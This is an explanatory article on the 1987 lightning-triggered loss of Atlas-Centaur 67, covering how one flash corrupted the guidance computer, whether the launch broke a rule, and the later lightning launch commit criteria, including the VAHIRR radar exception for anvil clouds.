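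The National Research Council also found that, at the time of the accident, NASA and the Air Force operated the world's largest network of field mills but had not yet included its measurements in the weather criteria to guard against triggered lightning. This agrees with Harris's account of Atlas-Centaur. However, the council's statement appears to cover all vehicles, which is hard to reconcile with Harris's account of the Shuttle limit. NASA may have intended that limit mainly to guard against natural lightning.

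The lack of a crew and the cost of a delay could justify a higher field limit for Atlas-Centaur than for the Shuttle, but not the absence of a limit. A cloud that could trigger lightning on the Shuttle could do the same to another large rocket, and this one carried a satellite worth more than the rocket itself.

Uman, an outside critic, also blamed training, saying that the Air Force reassigned its forecasters every couple of years and gave them no courses in atmospheric electricity. The council also saw a need for better training and recommended a new facility at Kennedy Space Center to provide it. It praised the forecasters' skill and dedication and placed more of the blame on their equipment, their techniques and NASA's organisation. The Air Force supplied the forecasters at Kennedy, the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration supplied those at Johnson Space Center in Houston,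 and a private company served the launch site at Wallops Island. These groups reported to different parts of NASA.

NASA had already heard that criticism. In October 1986, five months before the loss of AC-67, one of its advisory panels had recommended a single office at the top level of Shuttle operations to direct weather support. NASA appointed a director for such an office in December 1987.

### From one flash to a false command

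Lightning struck the rocket at 4:22:49 p.m., about 48 seconds after lift-off by most accounts, though the NASA safety office's summary, *Lightning Strike Mishap 1987*, gives 49. Christian and colleagues report that the investigation board identified a single triggered flash between cloud and ground with at least four return strokes. A return stroke is a surge of current along a channel that the flash has already opened, and several can occur within a fraction of a second. The rocket had already disappeared into the cloud when lightning struck, but NASA's cameras recorded the lightning running from the rocket's position to the ground near the pad.

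Early news reports differed on the number of lightning bolts. Busse first spoke of four bolts near the rocket. In April, after searchers recovered parts of the nose fairing (the shell around the satellite), reporters wrote of as many as nine strikes. But Harris had described nine areas of damage consistent with lightning, mostly scorch marks, and had said nobody knew how many bolts caused them. One flash can leave several marks on a moving rocket because successive surges of current may attach to its skin at different points.

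Almost at once, the radio data showed a loud noise picked up by a microphone in the nose, fluctuating battery voltages, and electrical faults in both the Atlas booster and the Centaur stage above it.

The fatal fault was in the Centaur's digital computer unit, which also steered the Atlas. Because a lightning current changes very quickly, its magnetic field can induce a voltage in nearby wires. The current also produces a large voltage wherever it meets high impedance, or opposition to its flow, and this can cause arcing, in which a spark jumps across a gap. NASA's *Design Considerations for Lightning Strike Survivability* attributes the false command on AC-67 to such arcing. According to Christian and colleagues, the lightning apparently sent a brief signal into the computer's wiring that changed one location in its memory.

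That location held a value used to calculate yaw commands, which turn the rocket's nose left or right. The altered value caused the computer to command the Atlas engines to swing to the limit of their travel. The sideways thrust turned the nose away from the direction of flight, and the rocket broke apart because it was not built to withstand the force of air striking its side.

Data from the rocket stopped 52 seconds after lift-off, about four seconds after the strike. At about 70 seconds the range safety officer sent a destruct command to protect people below from large pieces of debris. The Space Review reports that the rocket never received the command and broke up without it. The same article puts the sharp turn at 59 seconds, which cannot be right if the turn caused the breakup and the breakup cut off the data at 52 seconds.

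In April, searchers recovered the computer from the sea off the Cape, still sealed and apparently intact. NASA planned to send it to its manufacturer, Teledyne, so that engineers could try to read its memory and check it for damage from electrical currents. Because the data link was lost so soon after the strike, the memory was the most direct evidence of why the computer had issued the command.

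Apollo 12 had survived partly because the computer steering its Saturn V rejected implausible sensor readings. That kind of check would probably not have saved AC-67, whose sensors could have been working perfectly. The error was in a stored value that the computer used to turn their readings into a steering command.

Engineers already had evidence that lightning could disturb an Atlas-Centaur's electronics, because a flash near the launch pad had upset several components of an earlier vehicle, AC-43. After the loss of AC-67, NASA issued shielding guidelines that call for twisting each signal wire together with its return wire, so that the voltages induced in the two tend to cancel, and enclosing the pair in copper braid connected to the vehicle's structure at both ends. The guidelines also call for extra protection for memory devices. NASA credits such changes with keeping electrical disturbances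 from affecting flights of the later Atlas II. That record is weak evidence for the shielding, because those rockets also flew under stricter weather rules and may never have been exposed to a comparable flash.

### Whether the launch broke a rule

The first official statements defended the launch team. At his briefing on 30 March, Busse said that as far as he knew, the team had not violated any launch restriction, including the five-mile limit on lightning. He stressed that his information was preliminary, and the full board had not yet met. In April, UPI still described the weather as technically acceptable under the Atlas-Centaur guidelines.

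The board's final report, dated 15 July 1987, was less favourable. It found "no convincing evidence" that the launch crew had met an important criterion, avoiding potential electrical hazards, as quoted in *The Cape, Chapter 3, Section 6*. This finding also shows that Harris's description of the rules was incomplete, because Busse's figures would have been good evidence of compliance if the five-mile limit had been the only electrical constraint.

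The board's wording required the team to show that the launch was safe, whereas Busse had been asking whether anyone could point to a violation. A launch made with poor data could meet Busse's standard and still fail the board's. The "Prove It's Safe" approach of the current rules applies the board's standard.

The board's phrase does not identify a particular rule, but it most likely refers to the limit on cloud depth. According to The Space Review, that limit was meant to prevent an electrical discharge that could damage the rocket's electronics, which is almost the same hazard that the board named. The rule applied whether or not anyone saw lightning, so it could be broken even though the ground strikes were distant. The heavy overcast suggests that the clouds were deep. In similar weather in 1969, Apollo 12 flew through clouds that reached well above the freezing level and were almost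 four times as deep as the 5,000 ft limit. The clouds of 26 March could have been far thinner than those and still have broken the rule.

It is less certain why the team passed over this limit. One explanation is that, with the reconnaissance aircraft on the ground, the team lacked data and treated the absence of a clear violation as permission to launch. The team could also have misunderstood the rule, since it referred to depth and temperature and not to electricity. Harris left it out when he listed the electrical constraints, even though he was speaking after the accident, when NASA had every reason to look for such a rule. If he was repeating what the launch team believed, the team may have thought of cloud depth as a general weather limit and of lightning within five miles as the electrical one. That would explain why no one stopped the countdown despite strong field readings and a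 deep, cold cloud.

The launch is less likely to have broken the thunderstorm rules, because the official descriptions of the weather emphasise overcast and rain. But conflicting aircraft reports left doubt about whether the flight path was clear of storms, so the team may have failed to prove compliance with those rules as well.

### Poor rules and poor use of them

The Space Review article concludes that the existing restrictions were adequate and that the launch team ignored them. It contrasts AC-67 with the Space Shuttle *Challenger*, lost 14 months earlier after a launch in unusually cold weather. The Atlas-Centaur team had a relevant rule about clouds, whereas NASA had no temperature limit for Shuttle launches. The article reports that General Dynamics' launch conductor walked out of the blockhouse after the accident, looked at the sky and asked in disbelief whether he had launched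 the rocket into that.

This judgement is persuasive about the launch itself. If the cloud-depth rule was in force as the article describes it, a team that insisted on proof of compliance would have held the countdown, even though nobody had set a field limit for the rocket.

But the rules were still poor. A sensor near the pad was measuring a strong electric field, and no Atlas-Centaur rule required anyone to act on it. The Shuttle's limit would have stopped the launch without anyone having to judge the depth of the cloud or the type of storm. Willett and colleagues, most of them members of the Lightning Advisory Panel, call the relatively simple rules of the mid-twentieth century "inadequate". They also record that the Air Force improved its lightning instruments and training procedures after the accident. John Madura, who then commanded its weather squadron at the Cape, helped lead that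 work. The changes in training make sense only if part of the problem was how people had evaluated the weather, which better-written rules would not have corrected.

The two weaknesses also reinforced each other, because a limit on cloud depth is hard to apply when no aircraft can measure the cloud, and a team that cannot check a rule will be tempted to assume it has been met. The National Research Council found a related problem in the Shuttle programme. NASA had only crude data on how strong an electric field had to be for a spacecraft to trigger lightning, and launch directors tended to waive limits when conditions seemed marginal. They had issued an average of two waivers per launch.

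Making the rules stricter could therefore have made them less effective. Proposed new Shuttle rules would have prevented a launch or landing with almost any thunderstorm cloud nearby, and the council feared that launch directors would eventually have to waive them. It also thought that fear of triggered lightning might already be leading managers to delay for almost any cloud overhead. Its most urgent recommendations included an aircraft to measure electric fields along the launch path, so that forecasters could identify clouds that were safe to fly through.

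## The rewritten rules of 1988 and the Lightning Advisory Panel

The loss of Atlas-Centaur 67 in 1987 led to two reports in the summer of 1988. In July the National Research Council published its review of NASA's weather support. On 31 August the Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit organisation that advises the Air Force on its space programmes, issued a study, edited by H. Heritage, of the lightning rules. According to Willett and colleagues, the "Heritage Committee" investigated the weather around the accident, reviewed what scientists then knew about charged clouds and triggered lightning, and proposed new rules, giving reasons for them. NASA and the Air Force overhauled their rules that year. McNamara, Roeder and Merceret point out in *The 2009 Update To The Lightning Launch Commit Criteria* that much of the new set was still in force two decades later.

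Neither group had much evidence for setting limits. A rocket spends only a few minutes in the part of the atmosphere that has weather, and the council estimated that 30 years of launches and landings added up to a few days of exposure at most. Launch teams had also chosen good days to fly, so the flight record could not show how dangerous a given cloud was. In autumn 1988 researchers flew an aircraft with electric field sensors near the launch site to start collecting the missing evidence. *Aircraft measurements of electrified clouds at Kennedy Space Center* states that no one had yet been able to define safe launch conditions numerically using ground instruments and the limited knowledge of Florida's clouds.

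### Training, instruments and proof

Willett and colleagues later concluded that poor training and evaluation of the weather did more to cause the 1987 accident than the rules did, although they called those rules "very deficient". Their account helps explain why the launch team did not enforce the limit on cloud depth. The team had no radar or aircraft data, so it estimated the temperature and thickness of the clouds from balloon data, which required several risky assumptions, and launched when the result did not prove a violation. The current rules require "clear and convincing evidence" mainly to prevent this from happening again.

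The council made five main recommendations. It wanted NASA to measure how each kind of weather endangers a vehicle and to base launch criteria on the results. It also wanted NASA to install better instruments, develop better forecasting methods, give its new Weather Support Office clear authority and a budget, and build a research and forecasting facility at Kennedy Space Center.

The last of these addressed a staffing problem. The Air Force forecasters at the Cape and the weather group in Houston spent their time on daily operations. Neither was assigned to do research or had enough people to introduce new instruments. At the proposed facility, visiting scientists would test new techniques, and working forecasters would train on them before using them in a countdown.

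The council gave instruments the highest priority because launch teams most needed forecasts for the next two hours or less, and the quality of these forecasts depended on good observations. NASA and the Air Force eventually supplied much of what the council asked for. According to a NASA fact sheet, by 2004 forecasters were receiving data directly from the field mills, a system that located ground strikes, and the Lightning Detection and Ranging system, which also detected flashes inside clouds.

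The council's proposal to measure electric fields along the flight path from an aircraft proved less practical. The rules came to include a provision that let the launch team disregard seven other rules if the field along the path had stayed below a set limit for 15 minutes. But nobody could apply it, and the 2009 revision removed it. McNamara and colleagues explain that the field can change quickly over distance and time, so covering the whole path would require a large and costly fleet. The aircraft would also have to retreat about 10 nautical miles (18.5 km) some 12 minutes before launch, so their last readings could be out of date by liftoff.

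### Limits set without measurements

One exception in the Heritage Committee's proposal applied only if the electric field at the ground had stayed below 1,000 V/m within 5 nautical miles (9.3 km) of the pad for the 15 minutes before launch. The current rules use the same time and distance. The launch team must wait 15 minutes after a reading of 1,500 V/m or more within 5 nautical miles of the flight path. A reading from 1,000 V/m up to 1,500 V/m requires the same wait unless the clouds nearby are transparent or too warm to be generating charge.

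The 1988 report gave no specific reason for either the 15-minute or the 5-nautical-mile limit. Willett and colleagues call such inherited limits "legacy provisions" and acknowledge that nobody has run experiments to test them. The Lightning Advisory Panel has reviewed them repeatedly, often with little directly relevant data, and considers them safe and not overly cautious.

The 15-minute wait is long enough for charge that lightning leaves in clear air. At an altitude of 10 km, this charge decays with a time constant of about 20 seconds, so almost none remains after 15 minutes, or 45 time constants. Inside a cloud, the wait may be far too short, since researchers have measured strong fields that lasted for more than an hour. In clouds, the launch team therefore depends on the field mills continuing to give high readings and on the separate rules for each type of cloud.

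A rough calculation also makes the 5-mile radius plausible. Suppose that a cloud over the flight path holds a compact charge Q of 20 coulombs, the amount that Brook, Holmes and Moore inferred for one of the Apollo 12 flashes, at a height h of 7.4 km. Because the ground conducts, the field at a mill a horizontal distance d away is

E = 2kQh ÷ (h² + d²)^(3/2),

where k is Coulomb's constant, about 9 × 10⁹ in standard units. Directly under the charge, the mill would read about 6,600 V/m. At 5 nautical miles it would read about 1,600 V/m, still enough to stop the launch, but at 10 nautical miles only about 340 V/m. A mill much more than 6 nautical miles away would therefore miss this charge. Real clouds hold charges of both signs that partly cancel, so the calculation shows only that the radius is reasonable. It cannot show that 5 is better than 4 or 6.

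Other limits came from conventions developed for different purposes. Weather observers record the end of a storm 15 minutes after the last thunder, and the 30-minute wait after lightning is twice that. The radar limits for precipitation and moderate precipitation, 18 and 30 dBZ, were the two lowest intensity levels on weather radars that the National Weather Service began installing in the late 1950s.

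In 1996, on even less evidence, the ranges restricted flight through clouds that form above fires. A large wildfire was burning near Vandenberg, and staff there had heard anecdotal reports of lightning from such clouds and asked whether they needed a rule. The panel chose not to set a limit for volcanic plumes because scientists understand their electrification poorly. It relies on the Good Sense Rule to keep rockets out of them.

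A cautious round number is a reasonable starting point when waiting for data would mean either not launching or launching without a limit. But if nobody records the reason for the number, anyone who later wants to change it cannot tell how much of it is safety margin.

Later data can sometimes provide the support a rule lacked. In a 2016 report, Willett and colleagues tested the rule that keeps rockets 10 nautical miles from a thunderstorm. They assumed the worst case, with a storm just beyond that distance producing one flash every 30 minutes. A flash can extend far outside its storm and leave charge along its channel, which a rocket could then discharge. From observations of how far flashes travel, they estimated a 3.2 in 10,000 chance that the rocket would trigger lightning. The estimate used the panel's cautious threshold of 3 kV/m. Doubling the threshold halves both the distance at which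 the channel is dangerous and the probability of triggering lightning. The average risk should be much lower, because few launches take place with a storm at the limit.

### From competing advice to a standing panel

The Heritage Committee was one of several groups proposing new rules after the accident. Roeder and McNamara report that the various studies and working groups made competing and sometimes contradictory recommendations. The Air Force's 45th Weather Squadron and NASA Headquarters therefore formed a Peer Review Committee to advise them, which later became the Lightning Advisory Panel. John Madura, the squadron's commander, played a key role in founding it.

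Accounts differ slightly on the order of events. Roeder and McNamara write that forming the committee led to the 1988 revision, while Willett and colleagues treat the Heritage report as older than the panel. Both can be right if the new committee reviewed and adopted rules that the Heritage group had largely drafted. That would also explain why the panel inherited limits without knowing the reasons for them.

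The panel's members specialize in atmospheric electricity and related subjects such as cloud physics, large-scale atmospheric motion, and statistics. In 2009 it had seven members. E. Philip Krider of the University of Arizona chaired it, and the others came from the University of Alabama in Huntsville, the National Center for Atmospheric Research, the National Severe Storms Laboratory, the Aerospace Corporation (two members), and private consulting. By 2016 it had nine members. Six of the earlier seven remained, and the new members were one from the University of Mississippi, one from the University of Arizona, and one who had retired from Kennedy Space Center.

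In *Avoiding Triggered Lightning Threat to Space Launch from the Eastern Range*, Roeder, Sardonia and colleagues call the panel independent. None of its seven members in 2009 worked directly for NASA or the Air Force, the two agencies it was set up to advise. But the panel works closely with the people who apply the rules, partly to make sure that launch teams can use its recommendations.

The panel also has no power to change a rule by itself. As Roeder and colleagues described the process in 1999, a proposal went through four steps:

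1. The Lightning Advisory Panel recommended the change or gave advice on it.
2. An Inter-Agency Coordinating Council reviewed the recommendation.
3. The Joint USAF/NASA Range Safety Panel, NASA, the Air Force ranges and the launch contractors approved it.
4. The ranges put the new rule into operation in coordination with their launch customers.

This sequence separates the scientific question of when a cloud is dangerous from the decision to adopt a rule. It also lets companies that want to launch take part in the approval. NASA (2017) first issued the rules as a formal technical standard, and the agency now develops them with the Space Force and the FAA.

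### Revising a rule and waiving one

Unlike a revision, a waiver lets one launch break a rule without changing the rule for later launches. Waivers had been common on Shuttle launches before 1988. The National Research Council thought better data on the hazards would reduce the temptation to grant them, because a director who doubts a limit is more likely to waive it.

NASA also tried to make its criteria harder to reinterpret. The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, which reviews safety across NASA and is separate from the lightning group, worried that the Shuttle's criteria mixed "redlines", limits that must stop a countdown, with values that the team could interpret. The panel's *NASA Response to Panel Annual Report, March 1988* records this concern and NASA's September 1988 reply that it had removed the ambiguous guidelines, kept only true redlines, and was automating as many of these as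 it could. NASA added that the new redlines had no built-in margins.

The lightning rules include safety margins, such as the factor of two in the panel's 3 kV/m threshold. A launch director who knows that a limit is generous can argue that breaking it slightly would be safe. That argument is risky because nobody knows exactly how large the margin is.

By the end of the Shuttle programme, NASA had ruled out that argument. From the STS-129 mission in 2009, NASA's *Launch Commit Criteria and Background* stated that the weather constraints "shall not be waived". Any change to the lightning section had to be coordinated with the Air Force's range safety office. The launch director could hold the countdown at any time because of unstable weather, even if the launch met every rule.

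A rule that cannot be waived can still be flexible if it includes exceptions written in advance. The same NASA document forbade a launch after the air had been too cold for more than 30 minutes, but it allowed the vehicle time to recover. The team added up the heat lost during the cold spell and the heat regained afterwards in five-minute steps, and could launch once the total became positive. The field-mill exceptions in the lightning rules likewise allow a launch when specified measurements show that a particular danger is absent.

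In early summer 1996, high electric field readings on the morning of a Shuttle countdown threatened to scrub the launch and raised the question of whether to waive the rule or revise it. Forecasters at the Cape had noticed for years that readings sometimes rose above the limit just after sunrise with no significant cloud nearby. Usually only one field mill was affected, which suggested a shallow and harmless layer of charge. Earlier in the decade, the ranges had revised the rules to allow readings between 1,000 and 1,500 V/m if a documented harmless effect was causing them, but nobody had yet listed any such effect.

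The readings fell in time and the Shuttle launched on schedule. Later that summer NASA paid for an experiment that sent field sensors through the layer on balloons and confirmed that the layer was shallow. The sunrise effect became the first entry on the list. The ranges later replaced the list with the current exception, which depends on the clouds nearby and applies regardless of what causes the reading. Forecasters had probably been right about the sunrise effect. NASA nearly lost a launch day because of the strict rule, but the evidence gathered afterwards benefited every later launch, which a waiver would not have done.

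A revision can still come at a convenient time. The agencies approved the 2009 rules on 24 October, and NASA used them four days later to launch Ares I-X, an uncrewed test rocket. On 23 November, the new rules allowed an Atlas launch that the old ones would have delayed by a day, which would have cost $1.4 million. The timing alone is not suspicious, because the changes relied mainly on measurements from 2000 and 2001. A change proposed to allow a particular launch, based on evidence collected that week, would be much harder to distinguish from a waiver.

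### One set of rules for every rocket

At the time of the 1987 accident, the Shuttle's launch rules limited the electric field at the ground, but Atlas-Centaur's did not. The National Research Council recommended a single weather support programme for crewed and uncrewed flights, and the federal ranges now apply the same lightning rules to both. When Roeder and McNamara described the rules in the mid-2000s, the only exception at Cape Canaveral and Vandenberg was for test launches of Trident missiles, which had different operational requirements.

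McNamara and colleagues write that a main purpose of the rules is to protect the flight termination system, which lets safety officers destroy a rocket that has gone off course. Lightning that disabled both this system and the guidance could leave an uncontrolled rocket heading for a populated area. That danger supports common rules because it exists whether or not the rocket carries a crew or a valuable satellite. Common rules are also simpler to apply and reduce the cost of weather equipment.

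The disadvantage is that rockets differ in how easily they trigger lightning. The panel calculated its threshold for a large booster with a long exhaust plume. By the same method, a rocket and plume a third as long would need a field three times as strong to trigger lightning, yet the smaller rocket must avoid the same clouds unless its operator can justify an alternative limit. The rules already differ by vehicle in one case. Ice particles can charge a rocket when they strike it, and the rule against this exempts vehicles that have suitable surface treatment or have passed tests or analysis.

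### Publishing the reasons

After the Heritage report, 22 years passed before anyone published another formal rationale for the rules, which became much more complex in that time. New exceptions usually required another measurement, and the panel kept the older, stricter version for launch sites that could not take that measurement. Launch operators, range managers and safety staff repeatedly asked for briefings on where the rules came from and why they were necessary.

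The panel responded in 2010 with two documents. *A History of the Lightning Launch Commit Criteria* (Merceret, Willett and colleagues, 2010) records the successive versions of the rules and the development of the panel. The first edition of the *Rationales* explains the science behind each rule, and a 2016 update covers changes that the panel recommended in August 2014.

Willett and colleagues wrote mainly for the people who apply the rules and the engineers and managers who have to work within them. A short explanation follows each rule, and the appendices give the evidence in more detail. Willett and colleagues thought this necessary because managers do not always understand the assumptions behind the science they use. A launch team that knows why a rule exists should also find it easier to recognise a danger that its wording does not cover.

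Publication also lets outsiders check the panel's reasoning. By labelling the legacy provisions, the panel showed launch companies and other scientists where its evidence was weakest. But the explanations can lag behind the rules. The 2016 edition appeared more than two years after the recommendations it explained, and the foreword to NASA's current standard warns that the published rationale may not reflect the latest changes.

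### A small field and interested sponsors

Few people specialise in the electrical hazards that clouds pose to rockets, so the same names recur in the record. Krider served on the National Research Council's panel in 1988 and was chairing the Lightning Advisory Panel in 2016. In between, he studied electric fields at a launch site in Alaska, which led to a less restrictive rule there for clouds that form over mountains. Three panel members also co-wrote *Triggered Lightning Risk Assessment for RLVs at Three Commercial Sites* (Walterscheid, Peng and colleagues), an FAA-sponsored study of three proposed launch sites.

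The people who recommend the rules have also produced much of the supporting research, written the official explanation and helped to write the history. If they share a mistaken assumption, few outsiders could notice it. Repeated reviews of the legacy provisions are less reassuring when many of the same people conduct them. An operator who proposes an alternative limit may face the same difficulty, because the FAA has few experts to consult.

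The panel has some protection against this. It has added members over time. The rules also draw on publicly available research as well as the panel's own analysis, according to the foreword to NASA's standard. A scientist who disagrees can examine the data and the argument. Excluding people who had worked on the problem would make the panel look more independent but leave it with much less knowledge.

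The panel's dependence on the launch agencies is harder to assess. It advises organisations that lose time and money whenever a rule stops a launch. Madura, who helped found the panel, later managed the weather office at Kennedy Space Center for 21 years, where he sponsored improvements to the rules. NASA also paid for the 2010 *Rationales*, but through its Office of Safety and Mission Assurance, which has less reason than a launch programme to want weaker rules. The agencies also lose heavily if a rule is too lax, as they did in 1987.

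Sponsors may influence what the panel studies more than what it concludes. Roeder and McNamara explain that planners of a later series of research flights selected the rules that launches violated most often, that drew the most questions from customers and that seemed to offer the most room for additional launches. People notice an overly strict rule every time it delays a rocket, but they may not notice that a rule is too lax until lightning strikes. The flights still showed that one radar limit was too lax, and the ranges tightened it immediately.

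## Anvil clouds: limits tightened and relaxed on aircraft measurements

A thunderstorm's anvil can carry charge far from the storm, so a launch site with no storm nearby can lie under a cloud in which a rocket might trigger lightning. Until 1998, the modern rules treated an anvil still attached to its storm as part of that storm. A rocket had to keep as far from the anvil's outer edge as from the storm's core, where the charge forms.

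This was probably too strict for many anvils. An anvil normally receives its charge from the core rather than generating it, and that charge drains away at a rate that depends on the ice particles in the cloud, so some anvils should be harmless. But launch teams could not tell which ones, because screening layers on the top and bottom of an anvil can hide a strong field from instruments outside it. The only way to identify the harmless anvils was to fly through them and measure the field inside.

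Anvils also caused many of the delays. Roeder and McNamara report that planners chose anvils and thick layer clouds as the targets of a second series of research flights.

### The two aircraft campaigns

NASA sponsored the first Airborne Field Mill experiment from 1990 to 1992. The aircraft measured dangerous electric fields well outside the visible edges of active storms. Fields exceeded 10 kV/m as far as 5 km from growing cumulus clouds. Around active thunderstorm clouds, fields of up to 3 kV/m, the panel's threshold for triggered lightning, extended as far as 10 km. By 20 km they had fallen below 2 kV/m. In detached anvils, dangerous fields decayed in less than three hours.

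The ranges used these results in two revisions. In 1993 and 1994 they began to allow flight through some cumulus clouds with tops as cold as −5 °C, instead of the previous limit of +5 °C. In 1998 they separated the rule for attached anvils from the rule for storms. Until the ranges changed it after the next campaign, the anvil rule prohibited flight through any attached anvil and required a three-hour wait after lightning before a rocket could pass within 5 nautical miles (9.3 km) of one.

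The second campaign ran in the summer of 2000, the winter of 2001 and the summer of 2001. A Citation jet carried field mills and probes that counted and measured cloud particles from about a thousandth of a millimetre to several millimetres across. The first campaign had lacked these probes. The WSR-74C radar that the Cape used for launches and the National Weather Service's NEXRAD radar at Melbourne, Florida, scanned the same clouds from the ground. The team collected little data on thick layer clouds because of a drought, so most of the useful results concern anvils and the debris clouds left by decaying storms.

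The merged aircraft and radar files contained 105,433 records. Analysts removed those taken close to a storm core or soon after lightning, those from places without proper radar coverage, and duplicate versions of the same flights. That left 6,062 records from anvils and 1,489 from debris clouds. After they chose one radar reading for each measurement, 2,982 anvil records and 578 debris records remained. The sample was effectively smaller than these counts suggest, because successive measurements on a single pass through a cloud closely resemble one another.

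### A radar limit that was too lax

The first change from the second campaign made the rules stricter. The rules had defined the edge of a cloud as a radar reflectivity of 10 dBZ. Instruments on the aircraft measured electric fields strong enough to trigger lightning where the reflectivity was about 5 dBZ, in air classified as outside the cloud under the rules.

The ranges moved the edge to 0 dBZ. The extra 5 dBZ is a safety margin, a factor of about three in the strength of the radar return. Launch teams measure standoff distances from the cloud's edge, so moving the edge outward also enlarged the area that a rocket had to avoid. Roeder and McNamara date this change to 2003 and write that the ranges acted immediately, while McNamara and colleagues list it with the upgrades of 2005. The new edge was therefore probably in use by 2003 and became part of the larger revision two years later.

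The ranges relaxed the anvil rule only after the analysis of the flights ended in 2005. Waiting made sense because a limit that is too lax exposes every launch near an anvil to danger, while keeping a strict limit longer only means missing some launch opportunities.

### From reflectivity to VAHIRR

The flights also offered a way to identify safe anvils by radar. When the Citation flew from a region below about 10 dBZ into one with a stronger echo, the electric field often rose abruptly to the strength found in thunderstorms. Both the echo and the field depend on the larger ice particles from the storm's core.

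However, reflectivity at a single point did not reliably indicate the electric field. Willett and colleagues describe occasions when the field exceeded 3 kV/m although the echo at the aircraft was weak, with a much stronger echo a couple of kilometres away. The team therefore averaged the reflectivity over a larger volume, so that a nearby charged region would raise the value.

The team tried boxes of three sizes around the aircraft. With a cube 3 km on a side, a few strong fields still appeared at low average reflectivity. With columns 11 km or 21 km across, running from the freezing level, at about 5 km, up to 20 km, no field above 3 kV/m appeared when the average was below about 5 dBZ. The two columns gave similar results, and the team chose the narrower one because it sampled cloud closer to the flight path.

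Independent measurements support using a wide average. In 1996, analysts compared radar data with electric fields that the first campaign measured in thick winter clouds. Radar averages within 1 nautical mile of the aircraft missed some strong fields, but averages within 5 nautical miles gave a clear threshold below which fields were weak. The developers of the anvil measure did not know of this unpublished work, so it could not have influenced their choice.

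An average over a volume still leaves out the depth of the cloud. A deep anvil and a shallow one can have the same average reflectivity, but the deep one probably came from a larger storm that supplied it with more charge. The team therefore multiplied the average by the thickness:

VAHIRR = average reflectivity in the column (dBZ) × average cloud thickness (km).

VAHIRR stands for Volume-Averaged Height-Integrated Radar Reflectivity. The rules treated an anvil as safe to fly through if its VAHIRR was below 10 dBZ-km and the nearby part of the anvil was entirely colder than 0 °C. An anvil 2 km thick with an average reflectivity of 4 dBZ would meet this limit, with a value of 8 dBZ-km, but one 3 km thick with the same average would exceed it, with a value of 12 dBZ-km.

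The average includes only points with an echo of at least 0 dBZ. Some members of the team preferred a cutoff of −10 dBZ because leaving out weak echoes biases the average. Others argued that including them would dilute the signal. The team chose 0 dBZ after a comparison showed that it detected more of the strong fields and gave fewer false alarms.

VAHIRR is an index rather than a physical quantity such as the mass of ice in a column, because it multiplies a thickness by a value on the logarithmic dBZ scale. Its usefulness depends on how well it separates dangerous clouds from safe ones.

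The requirement that the anvil be colder than 0 °C came from physical reasoning, not from these statistics. An anvil that extends down to the level where falling ice melts might generate new charge, even without active convection.

Radar also has an advantage over waiting for charge to decay. Dye and Willett reported in 2007 that both the reflectivity and the electric field had increased again in some long-lived Florida anvils. A team that relied only on the time since the last lightning could launch into such a cloud, but a current radar scan should show the stronger echo.

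### Estimating a risk of one in 10,000

The ranges had set a safety target of no more than one strike in 10,000 launches. The flights could not test this directly. Analysts judged that similarity between neighbouring measurements reduced the effective sample size about tenfold, from several hundred records to a few dozen. They had to fit a curve to the electric fields the aircraft had measured and extend it to stronger fields that it had rarely or never encountered.

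Harry Koons made the first estimate, which provided the original justification for VAHIRR. He used extreme value analysis, fitting curves to the strongest fields in the sample. He concluded that in a million samples with VAHIRR near the limit, the strongest expected field would be no more than 3 kV/m. Koons died before he could write a full report, so Willett and colleagues reconstructed his work from his presentations and the memory of his colleague Paul O'Brien. They found an error in one of his definitions. The error rarely changed the calculated field by more than 1 per cent in the final analysis.

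O'Brien and Richard Walterscheid of the Aerospace Corporation later extended the method to debris clouds. The sample of debris clouds was too small for extreme value analysis, so they fitted a Weibull distribution, a flexible curve with two adjustable parameters, to all the measured fields. O'Brien then applied the same method to anvils. The chance that the field exceeds a value E is

P(E) = exp[−(E/E₀)^c].

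To get enough data, he included every record with VAHIRR up to 20 dBZ-km, twice the limit in the rule. For 584 anvil records, the best fit had E₀ = 913 V/m and c = 1.81. The chance of a field above 3 kV/m was therefore

exp[−(3,000/913)^1.81] ≈ exp(−8.6) ≈ 0.0002, or about 2 in 10,000.

For debris clouds, the same method gave about 1 in 10 million.

For anvil clouds, the estimated chance of a field above 3 kV/m was about twice the target, and given the uncertainty in the fit, it could have been as high as 38 in 10,000. The panel still kept the VAHIRR limit, reasoning that the 3 kV/m threshold was deliberately cautious. With a threshold of 4 kV/m, the estimate falls to about 5 in 10 million, and at 5 kV/m even the upper end of the uncertainty range is well below the target.

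This argument is reasonable, but it uses up some of a safety margin that the panel had added because it did not know the true threshold. The result is also extremely sensitive to that threshold. Raising it by a third cuts the estimated risk by a factor of about 350. Lowering it to 2 kV/m raises the risk to

exp[−(2,000/913)^1.81] ≈ 0.016, or 160 in 10,000.

A threshold that low is unlikely. It corresponds to an exhaust plume more than 1 km long, which one model predicted but the panel discounted. Still, the calculation shows that the safety of the exception depends more on the threshold for triggering lightning than on the radar statistics. Better measurements of fields in anvils would make the curve less uncertain, but they would not show which of those fields a rocket can safely enter.

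The choice of statistical method matters almost as much. Koons estimated the risk at 3 kV/m at about one in a million, nearly 200 times lower than O'Brien's estimate. Willett and colleagues explain that, among the strongest measured fields, frequency drops very quickly as field strength increases, so a curve fitted only to those fields predicts a lower risk than one fitted to the whole sample. They consider O'Brien's method more conservative.

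The actual risk is lower than these numbers, partly because the analysis included clouds with twice the permitted VAHIRR. The estimate also applies only to launches that pass through a qualifying anvil. Most launches do not, so the average risk from anvils across all launches is smaller.

### The relaxed rules of 2005 and 2009

The ranges introduced the VAHIRR exception for anvils in the summer of 2005 and widened it in October 2009. The table gives the limits for an attached anvil. Each time is the wait after the last lightning in the anvil or its parent storm, and "low VAHIRR" also means that the nearby anvil must be colder than 0 °C.

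| Flight path | Before 2005 | 2005 | 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through the anvil | Never | 3 hours, with low VAHIRR | No wait with low VAHIRR; otherwise never |
| Up to 3 nautical miles away | 3 hours | 3 hours, or 30 minutes with low VAHIRR | No wait with low VAHIRR; otherwise never |
| 3 to 5 nautical miles away | 3 hours | 3 hours, or 30 minutes with low VAHIRR | 3 hours, or no wait if the nearby anvil is colder than 0 °C |
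| 5 to 10 nautical miles away | 30 minutes | 30 minutes | 30 minutes, or no wait if the nearby anvil is colder than 0 °C |

The changes for detached anvils were similar. Before 2005, a rocket could fly through one only if three hours had passed since the anvil separated from its storm and four hours since the last lightning in it. The 2005 exception cut the wait to 30 minutes when VAHIRR was low, and the 2009 revision removed the remaining wait.

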